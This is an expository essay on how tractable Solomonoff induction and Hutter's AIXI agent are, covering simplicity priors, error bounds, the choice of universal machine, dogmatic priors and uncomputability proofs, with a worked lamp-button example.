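# How tractable is Solomonoff induction over models of an environment?

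## What is Solomonoff induction over environment models?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it from a passive predictor to an agent, a system that acts and observes what follows. Each program then serves as a model of the agent's environment, a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to whatever the agent does.

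A short proof shows that Solomonoff induction's total prediction error is finite for any source of data that a computer could simulate. But no computer can carry out the exact calculation, so theorists use it mostly as a benchmark. The practical interest lies in feasible versions with a time limit or a narrower class of programs, and perhaps in trained neural networks, if these turn out to approximate it.

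### Programs and their weights

Solomonoff induction starts from a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on this machine. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low K(x), since a program needs only the pattern and the count. A record of two million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K(x) of about two million. Any program for one universal machine can run on another with a translator put in front of it, so switching machines changes K(x) by at most the length of the translator, whatever x is.

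K(x) places no limit on running time. Its time-bounded version, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of how learning relates to data compression, builds on measures of this kind because K(x) alone is a poor foundation for a theory of efficient learning. K^t(x) can be much larger than K(x). Consider a list of who wins under perfect play from each of ten thousand chess positions chosen by a simple rule. K of the list is low because a program needs only the rule, the laws of chess and an exhaustive search to produce it. But that search would take longer than anyone could wait, and for a modest t, the shortest program that finishes in time may be little shorter than a stored copy of the answers.

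The simplicity prior gives a program of length L a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain these weights with coin tosses. If we toss a coin for every bit of a program and run the result on the universal machine, the chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^-L. The definitions ensure that no program on the list is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

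Prediction now follows from ordinary probability. Write M(x) for the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, which is also the chance that the coin-tossed program prints x and then perhaps something more. The probability that the next symbol is 1, given x, is

M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

This is Bayesian updating with the simplicity prior over all programs. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next symbol add up to slightly less than 1. One can rescale them so that they add up to 1.

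*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) introduced this method as one of four models of induction, all for extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols. Solomonoff argued that almost any induction problem fits that form. He had strong heuristic arguments that three of the four models were equivalent, but he wrote in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented." The theorem that gave the method its reputation came in 1978.

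### Programs that answer actions

Unlike a sequence predictor, an agent acts, and its actions may affect what it observes next. An environment model is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations, possibly at random. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two machines that share a pair of tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes an observation on the other, and the agent reads the observation. Because of this order, the observation at step t can depend on the actions up to and including step t, but not on later ones. Each machine also has a private work tape, so an environment can have hidden state.

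A model is consistent if it could have produced the observations so far, given the actions taken. A small example shows why the actions matter. At each step, an agent can press a lamp's button or wait, and it then observes whether the lamp is dark (0) or lit (1). The lamp starts lit, and the agent has pressed six times and observed 010101. Suppose exactly three programs on the universal machine fit this history. Their lengths are invented and unrealistically short, but the arithmetic is the same for realistic lengths.

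| Program | Length | Rule | Weight | Share after 010101 | Next, if the agent presses | Next, if the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | The lamp changes at every step, whatever the agent does | 1/32 | 93.4% | dark | dark |
| B | 9 bits | The lamp changes only when the agent presses | 1/512 | 5.8% | dark | lit |
| C | 12 bits | The lamp changes at every step for six steps, then stays dark | 1/4096 | 0.7% | dark | dark |

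In units of 1/4096, the three weights are 128, 8 and 1. They add up to 137, and dividing each by 137 gives the shares. Program A is four bits shorter than B, so its weight is sixteen times as large.

If the agent presses a seventh time, all three programs predict a dark lamp, so seeing one leaves their shares unchanged. If the agent waits instead, A and C, with a combined share of 129/137 (94.2%), predict a dark lamp, and B, with the remaining 5.8%, predicts a lit one. A dark lamp eliminates B and moves A to 99.2% and C to 0.8%. A lit lamp eliminates A and C and moves B to 100%. In the full calculation no program would ever reach 100%, because infinitely many longer programs fit any finite history.

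Random models fit into the same scheme, except that they lose weight gradually. Each observation multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that observation. For example, a 6-bit program that sets the lamp by tossing a fair coin starts with a weight of 2^-6 and assigns the history 010101 a probability of 2^-6. Its weight would now be 2^-6 × 2^-6 = 2^-12, the same as program C's. Averaging over deterministic programs alone gives the same result up to a constant factor because, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, any random environment is equivalent to some weighted average of deterministic ones.

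### AIXI

The weighted average of the predictions of all models in a class is called a mixture. Write ν for an environment model and K(ν) for the length of its shortest program. The mixture over all models is then

ξ(observations | actions) = sum over ν of 2^-K(ν) × ν(observations | actions).

Hutter's AIXI is the ideal agent that plans using this mixture. He first described it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), as a combination of decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of induction. Decision theory specifies the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment, and Solomonoff's theory supplies a substitute for those probabilities when the agent does not know them. Each observation includes a numerical reward, and AIXI chooses actions to maximise the total reward it expects over its lifetime.

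An agent can find the best action by working backwards from the last step. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward under the mixture, given everything that has happened up to then. At the step before, the best action is the one with the highest expected total reward from that step and the last, assuming the agent acts optimally at the last step. Repeating this back to the present requires going through every possible future, averaging over observations and picking the best action at each step.

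Suppose the agent at the lamp gets one point for every step with the lamp lit. If A or C is the true program, the agent's choices make no difference. If B is true, pressing darkens the lamp and waiting keeps it lit. So AIXI waits, and B determines that choice despite having only 5.8% of the weight. Waiting also happens to be the informative action, because only waiting can distinguish A from B. More generally, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that actions which reduce uncertainty about the environment tend to raise long-run reward, so AIXI explores without any separate instruction to do so.

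*From AGI to ASI* also describes AIXI as optimal only on average. No agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the simplicity prior, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. This optimality is weaker than it may sound, since the prior defines the standard by which AIXI is best.

### The error bound

The argument for using the mixture as a predictor relies on a bound on its log loss, a standard measure of error for probabilistic predictions, and does not involve rewards. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is log2(1/p) bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and 0 for 1. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the losses add up, and the mixture's total loss on a sequence x is log2(1/M(x)).

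Let μ be the true source of the data, K the length of its shortest program, and x any sequence of n observations.

1. M(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms belongs to the true source. The whole sum is at least as large as that term: M(x) ≥ 2^-K × μ(x). This property is known as dominance.
2. Take logarithms and reverse the signs: log2(1/M(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + K.
3. The left side is the total loss of the mixture. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. The mixture's excess is therefore at most K bits.
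4. Nothing in K depends on n. The average excess per observation is at most K/n, which goes to zero as the sequence grows.

It is safer to say "about K bits", because the details of the definitions can add a constant. To illustrate the bound with the lamp, suppose program A is the true one, so K is 5. Over the first six observations, the mixture's total loss was log2(4096/137), or 4.90 bits, while A's was zero. If the agent then waits and sees a dark lamp, the mixture's total rises to 4.99 bits. At the eighth step, A outputs a lit lamp and C a dark one. When the lamp lights up, C is ruled out, and the mixture's total reaches exactly 5 bits and never rises again.

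Dominance holds for every model in the mixture, not only the true one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any model in it by at most a constant, on every sequence of outcomes. So even if no program describes the real world exactly, the mixture still predicts nearly as well as the best program available, with the extra loss bounded by that program's length.

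The expected excess log loss at a single step equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A standard inequality converts this into a bound on the difference between the probabilities themselves. For binary data, Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) gives a bound of about (K ln 2)/2 on the expected sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities over the entire sequence. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, this is roughly 347, so the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 on fewer than about 35,000 steps in expectation, even if the sequence never ends. More generally, according to Goldberg and colleagues, if a source has a program of s bits, the predictor is accurate to within ε on most steps once the number of observations is much larger than s/ε².

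How soon the mixture learns to predict a sequence depends on the length of the program that generates it, not on how orderly the sequence looks. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of every 74th digit in the binary expansion of π. These digits would look like noise to a person, but a short program generates them, so the mixture soon predicts them with near certainty.

The bound does not determine when the errors occur. Solomonoff concluded that the errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, which is true for most steps but not all. Rathmanner and Hutter work out the exceptions for a sequence of all ones. After n ones, the probability that the mixture gives to a zero is within a constant factor of 2^-K(n). This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because "print a million ones, then a zero" is a shorter program than the equivalent for 982,093. Program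 C in the lamp example is of this type. These increases in error are small, and their sum is finite.

A bound of K bits is uninformative until the number of binary observations, n, exceeds K, because a predictor that gives each outcome a probability of one half never loses more than n bits. If the shortest faithful model of an environment is a billion bits long, the guarantee is uninformative for the first billion observations. The guarantee also covers only predictions, not whether the agent identifies the correct model. For example, an agent that presses the button at every step will predict the lamp perfectly but never learn whether A or B is true.

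That last point matters more for agents than for passive predictors. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specifies that, for environment models, dominance has to hold for each sequence of actions. The derivation then holds for whatever actions the agent takes, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover actions it never tries. Hutter noted in 2000 that error bounds for his agent were hard to prove, and he had only a weak one, for a very limited setting. The obstacle is clear in an environment where the first action opens one of two doors and permanently locks the other. However well the agent predicts afterwards, it can't go back and collect what was behind the locked door.

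### What "tractable" can mean

Someone who doubts that all this is feasible may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers differ.

One question about tractability is whether any program could compute the prediction, given any amount of time. No program can do this for the exact mixture, which sums over all programs without a time limit. We can infer little from this about more limited versions.

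Another question is how long a time-limited search takes. If we allow only programs of at most l bits and stop each one after t steps, the calculation becomes finite. Hutter constructed a version of AIXI with these limits, whose computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. A computer could run it in principle, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the work, so it is impractical for all but small models.

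There might be a faster method than going through the programs one at a time. A problem with exponentially many candidates can still be easy if it has structure to exploit. For example, the number of routes across a road map grows exponentially with the size of the map, but navigation software uses the problem's structure to find the shortest one quickly. The search for models might also have such structure, either for all environments or only for some.

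Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. For n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which one can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. "Does some program of at most s bits print x within t steps?" is such a question if t counts towards the size of the problem, because anyone who has the program can run it for t steps and see whether it prints x. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP also has a polynomial-time solution, which is the P versus NP question.

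A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplication of two large primes is a familiar candidate, since the product is quick to compute but there is no known fast way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer. Modern cryptography needs one-way functions, although nobody has proved that any exist. They matter for induction because a learner sees only a program's output and must work back to a program, which can be hard even when the program runs quickly.

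## What does the simplicity prior do, and what justifies it?

Observations alone never determine what comes next, so every predictor needs some bias. The simplicity prior supplies one, and the dispute is over whether it is better justified than the alternatives.

### Counting the functions that fit

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows the need for a bias with a small example. Consider functions that take each whole number from 0 to 18 to another number in the same range. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and we want to know f(0). The other 16 points are free, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly 19^15 of them. If we initially give every function the same weight, each value of f(0) still has a probability of 1/19 after the three observations.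 Fifteen more observations, covering every remaining point except 0, would not change that probability.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which makes f(0) = 0. But the function

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

also fits all three observations, and it makes f(0) = 9. Nothing in the data favours the straight line over this cubic.

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems average performance uniformly over all possible problems, and a uniform average is itself a prior. Nobody can learn anything under that prior, because patternless functions vastly outnumber the rest. The theorems depend on that prior, but according to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often cite them to argue that there can be no general-purpose learning algorithm.

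Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we can't learn from experience alone which functions to expect, because the same count applies to whole problems as well as to single points. Among all the series of problems that fit our record, each function comes next equally often, however many functions we have already met. They make the same point about evolution, using a population of creatures that are each born with one fixed function and survive a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so the bias has to be there at the start.

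### Two arguments for short programs

A weak preference for short programs is unavoidable when there are infinitely many programs. Their weights add up to no more than 1, so at most a thousand programs can have a weight above 1/1000. Only finitely many programs can exceed any given weight, however small, so all programs beyond some length must fall below it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Against Occam's Razor* gives this argument and adds that it works for any ordering of the hypotheses, whatever "complexity" means.

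That generality is also a weakness, because the argument constrains only what happens far enough down the list. A prior could put 99% of its weight on a single billion-bit program and still satisfy it. As a reply to the comment points out, people could only ever write down finitely many hypotheses, and a prior over those can favour complexity as much as one likes. So the argument gives no reason to prefer a 10-bit program to a 20-bit one, let alone to halve the weight with each extra bit.

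A better argument is that a short hypothesis that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit by luck. If we try enough wrong hypotheses, one of them will match the data by accident, and there are few short hypotheses to try. To make this precise, suppose that each example comes independently from the same source, and call a hypothesis bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of new examples. A bad hypothesis gets one example right with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It gets m examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. For a class of N hypotheses, fixed in advance, this gives

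P(some bad hypothesis fits all m examples) ≤ N × e^(−εm).

The right side is no more than δ as soon as

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the Occam bound for a finite class. Because no program is the beginning of another, there are at most 2^L programs of L bits or fewer, so ln N is at most about 0.69 × L. With 7,700 examples, the chance (δ) that any program of up to 100 bits fits them all but errs on more than 1% of new examples is below 1 in 1,000. The same guarantee for programs of up to 1,000 bits requires about 70,000 examples.

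The assumption of independent examples rarely holds for an agent, whose observations depend on one another and on its actions. A more basic limitation is that the bound depends on the class only through its size, N. Ebtekar and colleagues compare three classes for their 19-point problem. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less and only 361 straight lines, so the bound requires fewer examples for the lines. But there are also 361 functions of the form x^3 − 4x^2 + ax + b, including the odd cubic from above. The derivation requires the class to be fixed before seeing the data, but someone who had chosen this class in advance would have the same protection against lucky fits as someone who had chosen straight lines.

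The two would differ only in whether their class contained a function that fit the data. The tailored class will usually fail to fit even a handful of examples if the truth is f(x) = x, and so will the straight lines if the truth is the cubic. We can guard against lucky fits by choosing a small class, but the bound doesn't determine which small class to choose.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2023) uses this kind of bound to build a qualified defence of simplicity. He argues that anyone who wants strong guarantees has a reason to put their assumptions into a simple class. Simplicity here is a property of the class, not of any single hypothesis in it. The guarantees compare a learner only with the best member of its class, so prior knowledge limits how far it makes sense to simplify. A sequel with the same main title (Sterkenburg, 2026)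 extends the defence to methods that trade some fit for simplicity. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple, which seems to me its main attraction, but for the same reason it can't show that short programs are likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more dismissive and finds the word "simplicity" too vague to be clearly useful in making decisions.

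### Short on which machine?

Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by the length of a program on a universal machine. But there are infinitely many universal machines, and the length depends on which one we use. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the problem with a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. Suppose a code first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges, so that the carrot is 0, the apple 10 and the orange 11. Halving the weight with each bit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code that uses a three-letter alphabet, with one letter per object, gives each object 1/3. Each prior gives equal weight to the letters of its code, so the carrot's probability depends on which code we choose.

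The standard reply is that switching machines changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator. Stated formally, this is the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

For the same reason, the two machines' mixtures differ in total log loss by at most about c bits on any sequence.

The theorem fixes two machines first and then lets x be any string. *Solomonoff induction*, also by Sterkenburg, points out that if we fix x first and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity can be as large as we like. For example, take a universal machine U and any string x, perhaps a record of everything an agent has observed so far. Define V as the machine that prints x if its program starts with 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal, and every program for U is one bit longer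 on V. Yet the complexity of x on V is 1 bit, however chaotic x is.

For the agent with the lamp, a change of machine could swap the lengths of programs A and B. B, in which only pressing changes the lamp, would then have 93.4% of the weight after the same six observations, and the agent would expect the lamp to stay lit if it waited. Waiting one step would show which machine had given the better odds. A predictor that keeps receiving informative data recovers from a poor choice of machine in this way, after a loss of at most about c bits, but the agent gets this data only if it chooses to wait.

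### How a bad machine can misdirect an agent

AIXI has no invariance theorem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an unlucky or malicious choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI behave badly for its whole lifetime.

In the lamp example, the agent still gets a point for every step with the lamp lit, and B is in fact true, so waiting while the lamp is lit would keep it lit forever. Another program, D, agrees with B as long as the agent keeps pressing, but predicts that the lamp will go dark for good the first time the agent waits. On a machine where D is short, D might have 90% of the weight and B the other 10%. Under either program, the lamp is lit half the time if the agent always presses. If the agent waits, it expects a 10% chance that the lamp stays lit forever and a 90% chance that it goes dark for good, for an average of one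 lit step in ten. The agent therefore presses. Because B and D predict the same result for every press, their weights never change, and the agent keeps pressing forever. It predicts every observation correctly but gets only half the points it could have had.

Leike and Hutter's general construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any computable policy (any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow). It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the designer of the prior picks a threshold ε. As long as the policy's expected average reward is above ε, AIXI follows it, because AIXI values deviating at less than ε, and while it follows the policy it never sees evidence against the prediction that deviating ends all reward.

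Suppose the task is to guess the bits of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the imposed policy gets every third bit right. AIXI will then average 1/3 per guess, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't bound to the policy, because later punishment can't deter it from deviating.

I am most struck by how small the change of machine can be. For a threshold of 1%, an ordinary program needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. A passive predictor using that machine would therefore lose at most about 7 more bits in total, however much data it saw, whereas the agent may never try anything new. Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which an agent with a fixed lifetime regards all actions as equally good. Each program on that machine starts with a string that scrambles the agent's actions, and since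 all such strings have equal weight, the actions don't affect the expected reward.

These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is the best agent on average. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine whose prior gives that policy a score within ε of the best possible.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example and recommends excluding such machines as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from the machines themselves, by looking for a stable distribution over them based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such distribution exists. Another option is to require a short translator to some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. A different remedy is to keep the prior and add exploration. Leike and Hutter cite an agent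 by Tor Lattimore whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero whichever machine it uses. However, the agent has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap, because little reward is achievable from inside one.

### Every predictor has a code that suits it

Sterkenburg's objection in *Solomonoff induction* also applies to passive prediction. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which a sequence of probability p takes about log2(1/p) bits. More likely sequences have shorter codewords, so any predictor favours sequences that are simple under its own code.

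Suppose a gambler believes that luck must turn and gives a probability of 0.9 to each outcome being different from the last. In the code that matches these beliefs, the sequence 0101010101 takes 3 bits and 0000000000 takes 31. If simplicity is measured by the length of this code, the gambler follows Occam's razor, and a run of zeros counts as complex.

The point also applies to attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction by limiting program length and running time. *Solomonoff induction* notes that, for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine on which that method is the only program within the limits. So describing any learning system, including a neural network, as an approximation of Solomonoff induction is uninformative unless we specify the machine.

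Sterkenburg also doubts that the error bound depends on simplicity. The proof needs only dominance, which any prior provides if it gives every model a positive weight. The excess loss relative to a model with weight w is then at most log2(1/w) bits. Generating the programs with a biased coin makes a program's weight depend on its mix of heads and tails as well as its length, yet the resulting family of universal priors is exactly the same. On this view, the advice to imitate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and a designer would do better to ask which biases a method has and what kind of data they suit.

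I think this is right about the guarantee that prediction errors eventually vanish, but less convincing about how soon they do. Learning an environment with prior weight w adds at most log2(1/w) bits of prediction loss, so the weights determine which environments can be learned with little loss. Any particular choice of weights therefore needs a justification that the proof doesn't provide.

### Length relative to what one already knows

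Ebtekar and colleagues concede that simplicity in the abstract can mean anything. They propose to measure how accessible a predictor is from a given "information vantage point", which is all the information the learner can already access. For a program on a networked computer, this includes the installed software, the stored data and whatever it can download. A copy of *Hamlet* is a long string, but a learner with a web connection needs only a short command to fetch it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls the dependence on a programming language the theory's main limitation and mentions this proposal as a possible solution.

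Formally, write q for the information at hand and M^q for the Solomonoff mixture over programs that can look things up in q. Let p be the full code of a rival predictor and x any sequence of observations. Their main theorem is that

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant.

Here I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which access to p, on top of q, would reduce the mixture's loss on x. It measures the information about the data that the rival had in advance and the learner lacked. A mixture with access to p can run p, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Giving it q as well adds at most another constant. By definition, the loss of the mixture with access to both is I(p : x | q) bits below that of M^q, which gives the bound.

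Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and the rival happens to contain a list of the results. The rival loses nothing, M^q loses about 1,000 bits, and the rival's advance knowledge is about 1,000 bits. Now suppose the rival is a weather model whose program is ten million bits long. The classical bound allows an excess loss of ten million bits. If the learner's disk already holds a copy of the model, the new bound allows only a constant, because q already contains all the information in the rival.

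A companion theorem shows that a procedure of r bits that starts from q, even with unlimited random numbers, produces rivals whose advance knowledge averages at most about r bits. A lucky guess can give one rival more, but the procedure can't reliably produce such rivals.

The classical bound is reassuring only if the environment has a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues consider that a weak basis, because our vantage point limits which predictors we could build but not how complicated the world may be. For the function on 19 points, it is easy to write a predictor that settles on f(x) = x after the single observation f(4) = 4. No one could write a predictor that picks out the odd cubic before seeing all three observations, except by putting equivalent information into its code. There are still 19^16 functions that fit the three observations, and M^q may still predict badly. But no predictor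 we could build from the same information would do much better, and this holds without assuming that the truth is simple.

The reply seems to me a good answer to the objection that any predictor will do. The gambler is free to use his own code, but he can't expect to beat M^q by much, while on a long run of zeros M^q will beat him by a wide margin. The constant still depends on a reference machine, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on one that keeps the constants small. They also acknowledge that when q is finite, their method is classical Solomonoff induction on another machine. But q describes the learner's actual situation, so it is less arbitrary than a machine picked from a list. Two learners with different information will still have different priors.

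A learner must also decide how to use its past data. Suppose it has seen a million zeros. If it treats them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, it becomes nearly certain that the next symbol is 0. If it puts them into q and starts afresh, it must keep a substantial probability for 1, because it is compared with predictors that face only the new data. Both are legitimate uses of the theorem, but they compare the learner with different predictors.

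The guarantee is also specific to log loss, which rewards hedging. If a predictor must commit to 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake, M^q gets every bit wrong on some sequences, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would get at least half of the bits right. And a bound on prediction loss does not protect AIXI from a dogmatic prior, since switching to a dogmatic machine can add as little as 7 bits to a predictor's loss, which would be absorbed by the constant in the bound.

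## Why can no computer carry out the exact calculation?

The exact prediction is the sum M(x followed by 1) divided by the sum M(x). Each sum runs over every program whose output begins with the string in parentheses, so to calculate it we would have to know which programs those are.

### Programs that have gone quiet

Suppose we run all the programs in parallel, starting new ones as we go. We include a program in the sum once it has printed the whole of x, and discard it if it prints something else or halts too early. But some programs will have printed part of x and still be running without printing anything more. Such a program may be stuck in an endless loop, or it may be one step away from printing the next symbol. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can determine which.

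In the lamp example, programs A, B and C fit the history 010101. Another program, E, is only 4 bits long. It returned 01010 for the first five presses and has been computing its sixth answer for a year. It might be searching for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and will return 1 only if it finds one. Until E answers, A has 93.4% of the weight. If E returns a 1 tomorrow, E will have 65.1% and A only 32.6%. If E then predicts a lit lamp for the seventh press, the probability of a dark lamp falls from 100% to 34.9%. However long we have waited, we can't rule out that E will return a 1, and the full calculation involves infinitely many programs like E.

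The total weight of the programs that have already printed x is a lower bound on M(x). Adding the weight of the programs that have neither printed x nor been ruled out gives an upper bound. The lower bound rises towards M(x) as we run the programs for longer, but the upper bound need not fall to M(x), because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and we can never rule all of them out.

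### Putnam's diagonal argument

The halting problem defeats the obvious method, but perhaps there is a cleverer one that doesn't involve running every program. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 rules this out. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define, by a formal rule, how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam wanted such a rule to catch on eventually to any pattern that a computer could generate, and he wanted a computer to be able to follow it. *Solomonoff induction* gives a short proof that no rule can do both:

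1. Take any computable predictor.
2. Build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. If it is more than 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. A computer can generate this sequence, because it can run the predictor.
4. The predictor never gives the bit that actually comes a probability above 1/2, so it never catches on. Its log loss is at least 1 bit per step, while a predictor that knew the sequence's program would lose nothing.

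Laplace's rule of succession says that after n bits, k of them ones, the next bit is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). To construct a sequence that defeats the rule, we make the next bit 0 whenever this probability is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third is 1, and then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010... A better predictor would predict this pattern, but the same procedure produces another sequence that defeats the better predictor.

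*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the argument to M. If a computer could calculate M's predictions, it could also generate a sequence in which M gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give the first n bits a probability of at most 2^-n. But the sequence would have a program of some fixed length K, so by dominance M would give those bits a probability of at least about 2^-K, however large n is. These bounds contradict each other when n is large enough. The proof works for every universal machine.

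Putnam believed that scientists could avoid this limit by keeping the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. Sterkenburg (2018) points out in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this succeeds only if someone proposes the true hypothesis. No computer can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing programs that stop producing output. So the sequence of proposed hypotheses is either uncomputable or leaves out some patterns. The limit applies to every method of prediction, Bayesian or not.

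*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar construction to show that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives the maximum reward forever after the first deviation. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some weight w in AIXI's mixture. After enough steps without reward, AIXI's expected future reward from following its own policy would be less than w. But the expected reward from deviating would be at least w, because the environment is consistent with every observation so far and has therefore lost no weight. AIXI would then not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

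### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A program can calculate a computable number to any precision we choose. If a number is only limit-computable, a program's successive answers converge on the right value, but we don't know how close they are at any given moment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". Between these two classes are quantities that a program can approach from below, with answers that never decrease or exceed the true value.

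| Quantity | Grade | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| M(x), the prior probability of the data | Approachable from below | Give a guaranteed minimum that keeps improving |
| The probability of the next symbol, given x | Limit computable | Give answers that converge but may rise or fall on the way, with no known margin of error |
| AIXI's best action, with an unlimited future | Not limit computable | Give provisional answers that may never settle on a best action |
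| An action within ε of the best, with a revised definition of value | Limit computable | Give answers that eventually settle on a good enough action, without any signal that they have settled |

The prediction is harder to approximate than M(x) because it is a ratio. Its numerator and denominator both rise as more programs print their output, so the ratio can move either way, as it did when E returned its sixth answer. *Solomonoff induction* uses a second diagonal sequence to show that no method can approach the prediction from below. The sequence starts with a run of ones, and M eventually gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. If we could approach that probability from below, we could eventually confirm that it is above 1/2. Each time we confirm this, we add a 0, then add ones until we can confirm it again. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M should learn to predict it,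 but M gives every one of those zeros a probability below 1/2.

Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable prediction to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point for a preliminary answer. A forecaster needs a number before the next observation arrives, and so must decide when to stop. If a computable rule decides this, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, no machine can follow the procedure. *Solomonoff induction* concludes from this that limit computability does not really make universal prediction achievable.

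AIXI is harder still for two reasons. The first is that actions can tie. When two actions are equally good, their estimated values may keep overtaking each other by ever smaller amounts. A program that always picks the current leader may then switch forever, and no finite calculation can confirm that the values are exactly equal. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can ignore small differences and stop switching. Leike and Hutter consider this a small sacrifice, since ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

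The other reason is that some environment models stop returning observations. Hutter's original formula for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The formula ranks the second action higher. The formula is also hard to compute, because confirming that a model continues forever would require checking infinitely many steps, any of which might never finish. Leike and Hutter instead count each reward when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. With this change and a tolerance of ε, the agent's choice becomes limit computable on every universal machine. Their proof that the original version is not limit computable uses a specially constructed universal machine, so the original might be limit computable on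 other machines, but it is not computable on any.

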